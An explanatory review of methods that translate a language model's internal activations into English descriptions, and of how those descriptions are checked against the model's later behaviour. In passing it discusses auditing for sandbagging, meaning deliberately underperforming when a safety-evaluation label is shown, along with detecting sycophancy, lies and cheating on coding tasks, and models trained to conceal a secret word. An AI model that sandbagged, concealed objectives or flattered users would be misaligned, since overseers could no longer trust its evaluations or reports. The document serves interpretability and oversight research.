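# Checking descriptions of a language model's internal states against what the model later does

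## What is being checked, and why is there no answer key?

Since 2024, researchers have built several methods that turn a language model's internal numbers into English sentences about what the model represents, plans or believes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and recorded the model's internal state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Another model converted that state into a few short paragraphs, which described a humorous verse about an animal and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely punchline. Opus 4.6 then finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

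Part of the description is false. It quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as if from the prompt, but the prompt contains no such phrase, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Anyone can check this by reading the prompt. The claim about the rabbit is harder to check. According to the description, the model was planning a rhyme before it wrote one, and there is no text to check that against. The word's later appearance is some evidence for this, but a reader who knew only that the line was about a carrot might have guessed a rabbit too.

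### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector and information from earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in many of these experiments, has 36 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 activations.

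None of these numbers is labeled. The target model is the model under study. A verbalizer is a second language model that takes the target's activations as input and writes text about them. This text is called a readout. Most of the evidence so far comes from two kinds of verbalizer: activation oracles, which answer questions, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation unprompted.

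### How an activation oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's *LatentQA* set out the basic task of answering open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training so that one model could answer many kinds of question.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Researchers run the target on some text and store the activations at the tokens that interest them. They then write a prompt for the oracle. It contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens (one for each stored activation) and a question, for instance whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. As the oracle processes this prompt, the researchers' code steps in after the second layer and changes the vector at each placeholder:

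h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the stored activation, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h and adds it to h. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle then writes an answer.

A plain copy of the target does this badly, so it needs fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target had a system prompt with a persona to adopt or a constraint to obey, and the oracle had to answer questions about how the target would behave. The second kind were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to twenty tokens before or after the place where the activations came from. For Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on one H100 GPU.

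In all of these examples, the right answer comes from a text or label that the researchers already have. The training contains no correct answers about unrecorded contents of the target's internal states, because nobody knows those answers. When an auditor later asks an oracle what the target is planning, the oracle has to generalise from easier questions.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

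An NLA doesn't use questions or labelled answers. Instead, one model turns an activation into text, and a second model turns the text back into an activation. The pair scores well if the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

The verbalizer, the half that writes the description, is again a copy of the target model. Its fixed prompt contains an instruction to explain a vector and one special token. Researchers replace that token's initial vector with the activation, scaled by a constant, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The other half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes the passages as input, and a learned linear transformation with an added constant converts its vector at the final token into an estimate of the original activation.

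Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor works without initial training. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a mid-model activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Claude sees only the text, so in practice its guesses describe the text.

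After that, joint training minimises the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h)

AV is the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor, h the original activation and z the readout. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several readouts for the same activation, and those that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward. A penalty keeps its style close to the English of the warm start.

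Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They divide the reconstructor's loss by the error of always guessing the average activation, then subtract that ratio from 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

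The loss rewards any text from which this particular reconstructor can rebuild the vector, whether or not the text is true or readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### Planted states and natural states

Whether a readout can be marked right or wrong depends on where the state came from. If researchers planted it, they know its content. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty models, each fine-tuned to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. They asked the oracle for the word, and it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another of their test models receives a coded instruction in its prompt and follows it without revealing it. Researchers can also plant a state by adding a vector for a concept directly to the activations,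 as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did with 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

These tests clearly show that a method can recover at least some content that the surrounding text does not state. It is less certain how far this result generalizes, because fine-tuning a model on a narrow task may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. The Taboo models were trained with 90% ordinary chat data mixed in because of this concern.

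Natural states arise in a model's ordinary operation. Examples include the rhyme in the couplet and a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were discussing that kind of suspicion when they wrote that "the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". Auditors mostly care about natural states because the point of an audit is to find what nobody put there on purpose.

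The input text cannot serve as the answer key, because a readout can agree with the text and still misdescribe the model's internal state, or depart from the text and describe that state correctly. In its summary of the activation oracle work, Anthropic imagines a target model that represents several facts about a user but has not combined them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself, and its readout would then be correct about the user but wrong about the target's internal state.

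A readout can also be wrong about the user but right about the model, as probably happened with early versions of Opus 4.6. These sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English, and well before the reply began, the NLA readouts described a user whose first language was Russian. Nothing in the prompt gave good grounds for this, so the readouts looked like inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless took them as a lead and suspected faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English and paired with replies left in the original language.

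### Good reconstruction is compatible with false claims

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a high FVE, the NLA's own score, cannot show that the readout is accurate. A successful reconstruction shows that the text holds enough information to pick out the activation, but the text can still misdescribe it, much as a wrong nickname, used consistently, still identifies the right person. Because the two halves of an NLA train together, they can converge on descriptions that are wrong but still allow accurate reconstruction.

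An unsupported specific in a readout is called a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined how often and where confabulations occur. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then used a smaller Claude model to split each readout into separate claims and check each claim against the text. Claims about a passage's theme were accurate more often than claims about names or details. For example, the readout for a passage on Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the right country and period. Most false claims were near misses of this kind.

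They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim recurred. Claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise readers to trust repeated themes over single statements. Deleting a true claim from a readout damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which means the score depends at least partly on truth. But the effect was noisy in individual cases, and false claims related to the passage helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones did. For example, the name of the wrong chronicle still conveys that the passage concerns Korean history. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

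In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose, though it should have fallen if training pushed out falsehoods. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation and bad writing rose together with reconstruction, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Their preprint also covers four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Over 75% of the claims in those readouts either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The readouts were still informative, since a judge model could use them to pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, when the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the readout correctly indicates that the final clause gives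 a real name but offers three different wrong names.

The two studies may disagree about whether the rate is flat or rising because the second used far smaller models, or because their judges and definitions of a false claim differed. Both used language models as judges. More training did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

Lek and colleagues cite a more drastic test of the same point, in which researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure but different warm-start guesses. For one NLA, Claude wrote its usual guesses about the text. For the other, the researchers told it to write statements that were related to the text but false. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the one trained on false statements had 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in readouts for 1,000 new texts. It found 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims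 to be true of the text, down from 21% just after the warm start, compared with 0.7% of the other's. So FVE barely distinguishes two verbalizers whose accuracy differs tenfold.

Some details qualify this result. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's final words correctly, and those words may account for much of the reconstruction. Training also removed some useless text. When the researchers made every guess end with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence vanished from the readouts within a hundred training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help tell them apart. Training seems to remove text that doesn't help with this, but a false statement that varies with the activation can help. The experiment used one small, dated model and 20,000 documents, and it has not been peer reviewed. The same researchers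 rated the Opus 4.6 NLA well ahead of their own, with 64% of its thematic claims and 24% of its claims about details true, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

Activation oracles have no reconstruction score, but their answers raise a similar problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that even their improved oracles hallucinate frequently. An oracle can also do well by text inversion, which means recovering the nearby text from the activation and answering from that. Asking the oracle several times and comparing its answers helps. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept only items where at least 80% of the answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only about a fifth of the items. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026)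 also found that agreement among repeated answers was the best-calibrated sign of confidence for free-text answers. Both results come from secret words that researchers had planted, and it is unknown whether agreement is equally informative about states that arise naturally.

That gap exists throughout the confabulation research. The percentages above cover only claims about the input text, because only those can be checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover claims about the model's thinking. Attempts to train confabulation away have the same gap. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims and a penalty for false ones, with a language model as judge. Their instructions to the judge list the model's inner state among the things the judge cannot check, and claims about it "earn nothing and cost nothing". If a verbalizer invents names and quotations,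 that is a reason to doubt what it writes about plans and beliefs. But its error rate for plans and beliefs could be higher or lower than its rate for names, and we can't tell which by counting errors about the text.

### Behaviour in place of the missing key

Researchers can observe what the target model does next, so they use a later act of the model to stand in for the unknown content of its internal state. Such an act is called a behavioural proxy, and three are in common use.

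- **The eventual answer.** In one test of Opus 4.6 researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The readouts suggested that the model had already worked out 491 for itself, and 491 is what it reported. A stricter version uses the forced answer, which the model gives when researchers cut off its reasoning and make it reply at once.
- **The choice.** Bazzani and Mossing put a misleading mark beside a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and had a judge decide from the readout whether the mark had swayed the model. They then removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. The result of such a comparison is a flip label.
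- **The reasoning trace.** Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Bauer and colleagues split such traces in two and trained their oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first.

An alternative check compares the readout with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. A probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and treats a high total as a yes. It predicts only the label it was trained on, so a new question needs a new probe.

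Probes and oracles can both produce graded scores, which are usually evaluated by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Accuracy can mislead because it also depends on the cutoff between yes and no. On a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its "No" was weaker when the right answer was yes, so its AUC was 0.83.

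Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations during a run to change what the model represents. It lets researchers alter a state and observe the effect, whereas with behavioural proxies they can only wait for the model to act. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the readout to steer. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in its text, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector, and often got a couplet ending in "mouse" or "house".

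## What does it show when a description matches what the model does next?

Every check against behaviour relies on three assumptions: the target model has a certain internal state, the state influences what the model does, and the readout accurately describes the state. If all three hold, the readout should predict the behaviour, and researchers can test whether it does.

An accurate description of a model's internal state should match what the model does next, but a match doesn't establish that the description is accurate, because a guess from the text can also match. For example, if the first line of a couplet mentions a carrot, a reader could guess that the second will mention a rabbit without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

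A verbalizer can make a correct prediction without reading the target's state in at least four ways. It can answer from recovered text, which is called text inversion. It can also do the target's task itself. The readouts that gave 491 as the answer to the rigged arithmetic problem came from a fine-tuned copy of Opus 4.6, which could in principle have recovered the problem and worked out the answer. Third, a verbalizer can draw on facts in its own weights, which are mostly the same facts the target has. Fourth, it can predict whatever the target usually does. If a model gives in to insistent users 80% of the time (an invented figure), a verbalizer that always predicts it will give in is right 80% of the time.

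### How much a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how often guessing would have produced it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after a hit = odds before × (hit rate when reading the state ÷ hit rate when guessing)

In an invented example, an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that a verbalizer reads the model's state and that it guesses from the text. Reading the state gives a correct prediction 90% of the time, and guessing gives one 70% of the time. After one correct prediction, the odds are 90 to 70 that the verbalizer reads the state, a probability of 56%, so the auditor has learned very little. On harder items, where reading the state still succeeds 90% of the time but guessing succeeds only 10% of the time, one correct prediction gives odds of 90 to 10, a probability of 90%.

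Testing more items helps distinguish a verbalizer that reads the state from one that guesses, but only if the auditor knows how often guessing succeeds. Over 100 of the easy items, a verbalizer that reads the state should get about 90 right and a guesser about 70, which is a clear difference. But if the auditor assumes a guessing rate of 70% when it is really 88%, then 90 correct answers out of 100 are little evidence that the verbalizer reads the state, and testing another thousand items won't correct that assumption.

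How strongly a match supports a description depends on the choice of items and how well the guessing rate is estimated. Researchers usually estimate that rate with a text-only baseline, a model that gets the same question and the text but no activations. The baseline should be about as capable as the verbalizer and have all the text that the verbalizer could have recovered from the activations. Otherwise, it will underestimate the guessing rate.

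### Text inversion

Text inversion is a serious worry because activation oracles are trained so heavily to do it. In Karvonen and colleagues' training, about 600,000 of the million examples require the oracle to produce the text before or after the activation.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the oracle on cases where recovering the text could not help. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, in which one version was complete and the other lacked information needed to solve it. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 bland segments from the target's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", which could occur in either version. The tokens were identical, but the target's state should have differed because only one problem was solvable.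 The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information.

This was a small test on one target model. The target may not have represented the gap at those particular tokens, in which case the oracle had nothing to read. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the oracle routinely reads states that the nearby text does not reveal.

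Another of their tests shows how a text-only baseline changes a result. They asked the oracle why Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, at about 2,300 points in its work on arithmetic problems. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could get right from the preceding text alone, and about 5% remained. The text-only baseline did much better with more text. It got none of 181 cases right when given only the tokens at the reading point, and 51 right when also given the user's prompt.

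In a follow-up, the researchers edited an earlier step of the target's reasoning so that it would turn back for a different reason, but left the tokens at the reading point unchanged. In one case the target was using an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit had it check the last digit instead. The oracle's description correctly changed from identities to digits. But the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the reading point, and across 15 edited cases every correct change repeated a keyword from that position. Without the edits, the oracle's correct descriptions would have looked like successes at reading the target's reasons.

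### Do readouts convey anything beyond the input?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested the issue more directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an ordinary language model, with no special training, and lets the model complete a prompt about it. LIT, the method from LatentQA (a forerunner of activation oracles), fine-tunes the verbalizer and gives it the activations for every token in the input.

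The test used facts of six kinds, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the constellation a star belongs to. The target processed a text that mentioned the subject, and the verbalizer had to name the missing fact from the target's activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. For comparison, the researchers gave the input text and the question to the same model without any activations. These are the mean accuracies over the six kinds of fact:

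| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average, but results varied among the six kinds of fact. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), and significantly worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). The activations may have helped with the athletes. Learning to answer briefly may also have helped LIT, since the text-only model tends to write more and only the first 20 tokens were scored.

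A tie of this kind shows that the test cannot distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge from one that recovers the question and answers it. It doesn't prove that LIT ignored the activations. The researchers then showed that the second method can work. They trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild the input from the target's activations at layer 15, and gave the rebuilt text to a plain copy of Llama. Using all the activations together, this procedure averaged 0.64 across the six published scores, again level with LIT, though it did less well on the athletes. Using one activation, the rebuilt text was worse, and the procedure matched Patchscopes on only about half of the kinds of fact.

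### What the verbalizer already knows

Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. It contains biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on these biographies, so in principle a correct answer could come only from the target's activations.

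In the first version of the data, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the attributes among the people so that names gave no clue to them, and accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When the verbalizer received activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts, which that target had never learned, better than the shuffled ones. In a third version, the people and their attributes were made up, and both methods scored zero on everything. Without the shuffled version, the 72% would have looked like good evidence that LIT could read what the target had learned.

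They also did the reverse, training the verbalizer on the made-up biographies and keeping them from the target, so an accurate readout should have contained none of these facts. LIT still gave the "correct" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the average, about 27%, was no lower than the 24% LIT reached in a related test where both models had learned such biographies, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference to the score.

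These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and methods older than the current oracles and NLAs, so the numbers may not hold for newer methods or other model sizes. The same problem can easily arise there, because a verbalizer normally starts as a copy of its target. A verbalizer from a different model family would share less with the target, but this approach has worked badly so far. When Ministral described Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy on the six kinds of fact was between 0 and 0.20.

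Shared knowledge also undermined a test much more like a real audit. Qwen3-32B refuses to discuss some topics that the Chinese government censors, or gives false answers about them, although it has learned the facts. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model was hiding information when it answered questions about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle revealed suppressed facts, but it did so more readily when it was given no activations, and on Falun Gong and Tiananmen it sometimes did better without activations than with them. An ordinary copy of Qwen with only the transcript did about as well on most prompts. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning had weakened the oracle's own censorship, so it was repeating facts it had already learned. The test used only three prompts, but it shows that a readout can be true and relevant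 without drawing on the activations.

Jakkli and colleagues recommend running the verbalizer with neither text nor activations as a standard check. It then has only its weights and the wording of the question, so any success shows how much those contribute. A text-only baseline also includes what someone could infer from the text. A readout that beats both is better evidence, though the text-only model may lack the verbalizer's training in answering such questions, which would make it worse at guessing.

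Some tests rule out these routes. In the Taboo game, the text near the activations never contains the secret word, and the oracle gets the same question whichever of the 20 words is the secret one. Without the activations, it could therefore be right at most one time in twenty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on this game, and their free-text answers were correct 22% to 43% of the time. So oracles can convey privileged information, at least about words that researchers have planted.

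### Which answers to trust

A confidence score can help an auditor who can't check an oracle's answer. The score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence score from each of their oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was between 0.40 and 0.53, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time. Sampling twenty answers and measuring how often they agreed worked much better, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.89 at the default setting. For three of the four oracles, the probability the oracle assigned to its own answer worked about as well. This method needs one answer instead of twenty, but turning the probability into a calibrated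 percentage takes labelled examples.

The best method needs a list of possible answers. The researchers computed the probability of the oracle answering with each of 20 candidate words and took the most probable one. This gave AUCs between 0.92 and 0.96 and raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Of the half of the answers with the highest confidence, at least nine in ten were right. The improvement came mostly from cases where the oracle, when writing freely, had given a generic answer such as "secret" or "password". In those cases, scoring the candidates found the right word a third to a half of the time, so the oracle had information that its written answer left out.

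An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list, so agreement among the oracle's answers is the practical choice. But agreement only shows that the oracle would probably give the same answer again. On the Taboo task, answers copied from the text or the question are always wrong, and they usually got lower confidence than correct ones. Where the text makes the answer easy to guess, a guess could be just as consistent as an accurate readout. An oracle with a habitual answer would also produce high agreement, and Jakkli and colleagues found one that gave the same few numbers whatever the arithmetic problem. High agreement is a reason to select a claim for checking, but the check still needs a baseline.

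### When behaviour is also the training target

Some verbalizers are trained on the model's behaviour as well as tested against it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Llama 3.1 8B. Its encoder converts the activation at each token into a list of 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, has to answer a question using only these concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions.

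In the first stage of training, the decoder uses the concepts from 16 tokens of web text to predict the next 16 tokens. In the second, it learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. The labels for these questions come from the target's behaviour. The dataset includes only dialogues after which the target's responses to several questions consistently fitted the attribute, so a "belief" in this dataset is a stable pattern in what the target says.

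A more recent activation oracle also learns from the target's behaviour. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (August 2026), Choi and colleagues describe training it for Qwen3.6-27B to predict behaviour and reconstruct the input text.

If a verbalizer was trained to predict the target model's behaviour, its correct predictions are weaker evidence that its descriptions are accurate than they might seem, because the training rewards a correct prediction however the verbalizer arrives at it. For instance, the verbalizer could learn that the target usually gives in when a user states a preference. It could then predict the target's answer just by detecting a stated preference in the activation. It would often be right, even when the target had some other reason for its answer.

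The concept list offers some protection, because an auditor can trace an answer back to the few concepts behind it. When Llama refuses a harmful request, its explanation typically refers to the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation refers to legal liability. Huang and colleagues found that concepts related to liability were indeed active. They treat this as a lead, which seems right, since the refusal would look the same whichever reason was the real one. The concept descriptions can also be odd. In one example, the target had information that the user was male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions such as the token "Jeff" in names and the name "Luis". These descriptions are useful for predicting that the target will assume the user is a man, but they are poor descriptions of what it represents.

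*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a preprint, discusses the same difficulty under the heading "introspection or modeling". Its method adds a new role, called the observer, to the target model and trains it on questions about the target's behaviour. The researchers tested how well the observer detected sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and other unwanted behaviour, with between 40 and 1,500 examples per test. The observer reached a mean AUC of 0.907. The activation oracle from Choi and colleagues reached 0.796, lower than the 0.828 reached by a more capable outside model that had only the transcript.

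The researchers tested whether the observer benefits from sharing the target's weights by training two larger models from other families on the same data. These had mean AUCs of only 0.684 and 0.647. This is a good comparison because a model could learn patterns in the target's behaviour without sharing its weights. But both models also did worse than the outside model without this training, so something besides not sharing the target's weights probably held them back. The preprint concludes that access to the weights helps, but it does not settle whether the observer can describe states that the target's outputs don't otherwise reflect.

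There is still a good case for training on behaviour, because anyone can run the target model and see what it does. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from Transluce, the research group behind Predictive Concept Decoders, proposes training an assistant on the results of about 100,000 experiments. Each experiment is a short program that changes something about the target and measures the effect on about 10,000 different inputs. One program checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. It gives the target the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, has another model rate the replies from 0 to 10, and reports whether the ratings drop by more than 1.5 points when the label is present. The correct answers come from running the programs, so they accurately record what the target did.

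On this view, an auditor should turn a question about the target's internal states into a question about what it would do under stated conditions. That is enough for many purposes. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care only whether it sandbags, in which case it hardly matters how a correct prediction was reached. It does matter when the model later faces situations that differ from the training experiments, because a prediction based on the model's habits can fail there even if one based on the actual cause might hold. Transluce itself warns that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

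### What a miss shows

A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. The readout may be wrong. It may accurately describe an activation recorded before the target had settled on a response. Or it may correctly describe a state that the target doesn't use for this answer. For example, a model can represent a user as a nurse without this affecting its answer about the capital of Peru.

In the invented figures from earlier, reading the state gave a hit on 90% of the hard items and guessing on 10%, so a single miss would lower the probability that the verbalizer reads the state from 50% to 10%. If the target uses the state on only half of the items, and even an accurate readout predicts no better than a guess on the rest, reading the state gives a hit only 50% of the time. A hit then still raises the probability from 50% to 83%, but a miss lowers it only to 36%. A loose link between state and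 behaviour therefore weakens the evidence from a miss much more than the evidence from a hit.

Even when the readout is at fault, the cause may simply be the choice of activations. For Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues got the secret word right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model's layers and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through. The number of activations matters too. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle for Qwen3-8B why the model was about to backtrack. Its average correctness score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the final token's activation to 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than Qwen3-8B itself did with the full text.

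A verbalizer can also have blind spots for particular subjects. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work in which Fornasiere and colleagues trained an oracle from each of two versions of OLMo-2, one with a fixation on Italian food and the other with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with its own base model but detected the other one. The pattern recurred with 20 secret-word models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also reports blind spots for specific concepts, in oracles for Qwen3-8B that differed only in which model their training activations came from. In an audit, an oracle made from the model under suspicion may therefore be least reliable about the trait the auditor wants to find.

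### Predicting an outcome and measuring a state

Psychologists who design tests have long dealt with a similar problem. A test has criterion validity if its scores predict some outcome, and construct validity if it measures the attribute its designers had in mind. An entrance exam may predict first-year grades well, but this doesn't establish that it measures reasoning ability, since family income might predict the same grades.

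Behavioural checks on readouts test criterion validity, which is whether a readout predicts what the model does. Supporting construct validity, which is whether the readout measures the internal state it is meant to describe, takes several kinds of evidence that fit together. For instance, the readout should change when the target's state changes and the nearby text does not, which Jakkli and colleagues tried to arrange with their incomplete problems. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, the verbalizer's own knowledge cannot easily explain the change.

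In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four criteria for counting something inside a language model as a belief. The representation should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the truth reasonably well. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent a claim and its negation as both true. It should also be uniform across different subjects, and it must play a part in producing what the model does. They argue that none of these criteria is sufficient alone.

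Every behavioural check assumes that the target model uses the representation being described. A match supports this assumption only indirectly. A representation that the model never uses could still correlate with its answers, because both depend on the same input, and a verbalizer that read this representation would predict the answers correctly. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the assumption by intervening. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then steered the models along the directions the probes had found, which reliably changed the models' behaviour. Their result concerns directions in the activations, so it supports a verbalizer's description only where it describes what those directions encode.

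## Can descriptions of a model's state foretell its answer?

In the simplest behavioural check, researchers take a readout after the target model has read a question but before it answers, then compare the readout with the answer. They don't have to plant a state or judge a motive, and a number or a letter is easy to mark. The results so far are mostly poor. The verbalizers probably caused some of the failures, but in other cases the target may not have had an answer yet.

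### Which answer to compare

Researchers can compare a readout with the model's eventual answer, the answer it gives if forced to respond at the point where they took the activations, or the correct answer, and all three can differ.

In an invented example, a model is working out 17 × 24 in steps. After it writes that 17 × 20 is 340, researchers interrupt a copy of the run and demand an answer, and the copy replies 400. In the undisturbed run, the model miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and answers 398. The correct answer is 408. An accurate readout from the moment of the interruption might mention 340, and perhaps 400 as a rough estimate. There would be no good reason for it to mention 398, because the model had not yet made the mistake that led to that answer. If the readout mentioned 408, the verbalizer may well have done the multiplication itself.

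The forced answer is the closest of these to the state at that moment, but demanding an answer adds new input and may set off a calculation that the model would not otherwise have made. The correct answer is the easiest to obtain, but a verbalizer can match it by solving the problem itself. Problems that the target model gets wrong are therefore more informative, because its answer then differs from the correct one.

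Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers in different runs, even though the activations over the prompt are the same every time. A readout from those activations can at best reflect how likely each answer is, so it should be compared with the answers from many runs.

### Asking an oracle for the coming answer

The clearest failure comes from Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), an earlier online version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They gave Qwen3-32B long arithmetic expressions and closed its reasoning section in advance, so the model had to answer immediately. They then asked an activation oracle what number the model was about to produce. They tested the oracle with activations from the whole prompt and with only those from the formatting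 tokens that open the model's turn.

The correct answers to four of the expressions were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. The oracle output "the number 10" in all four cases when asked whether the model was about to produce a number. With a different question, it gave 12 for two of the expressions and 123456789 for another. It gave the same few numbers even for the problem 1 + 1.

The published results compare the oracle's answers with the correct answers rather than with Qwen3-32B's own, and the model may well have got the harder expressions wrong when answering without any reasoning. This hardly matters, because an oracle that gives the same number for every problem cannot be tracking either set of answers. The researchers raise a more important caveat. The oracle might have a constant bias towards 10 while still ranking the right number high among its other candidates, and they did not test this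 rigorously. This is a serious possibility, because in the secret-word game, oracles that wrote a generic word had often given the right word a high probability. The test shows that the oracle's written answers are useless for this purpose, but it is weaker evidence that the oracle picked up nothing about the number.

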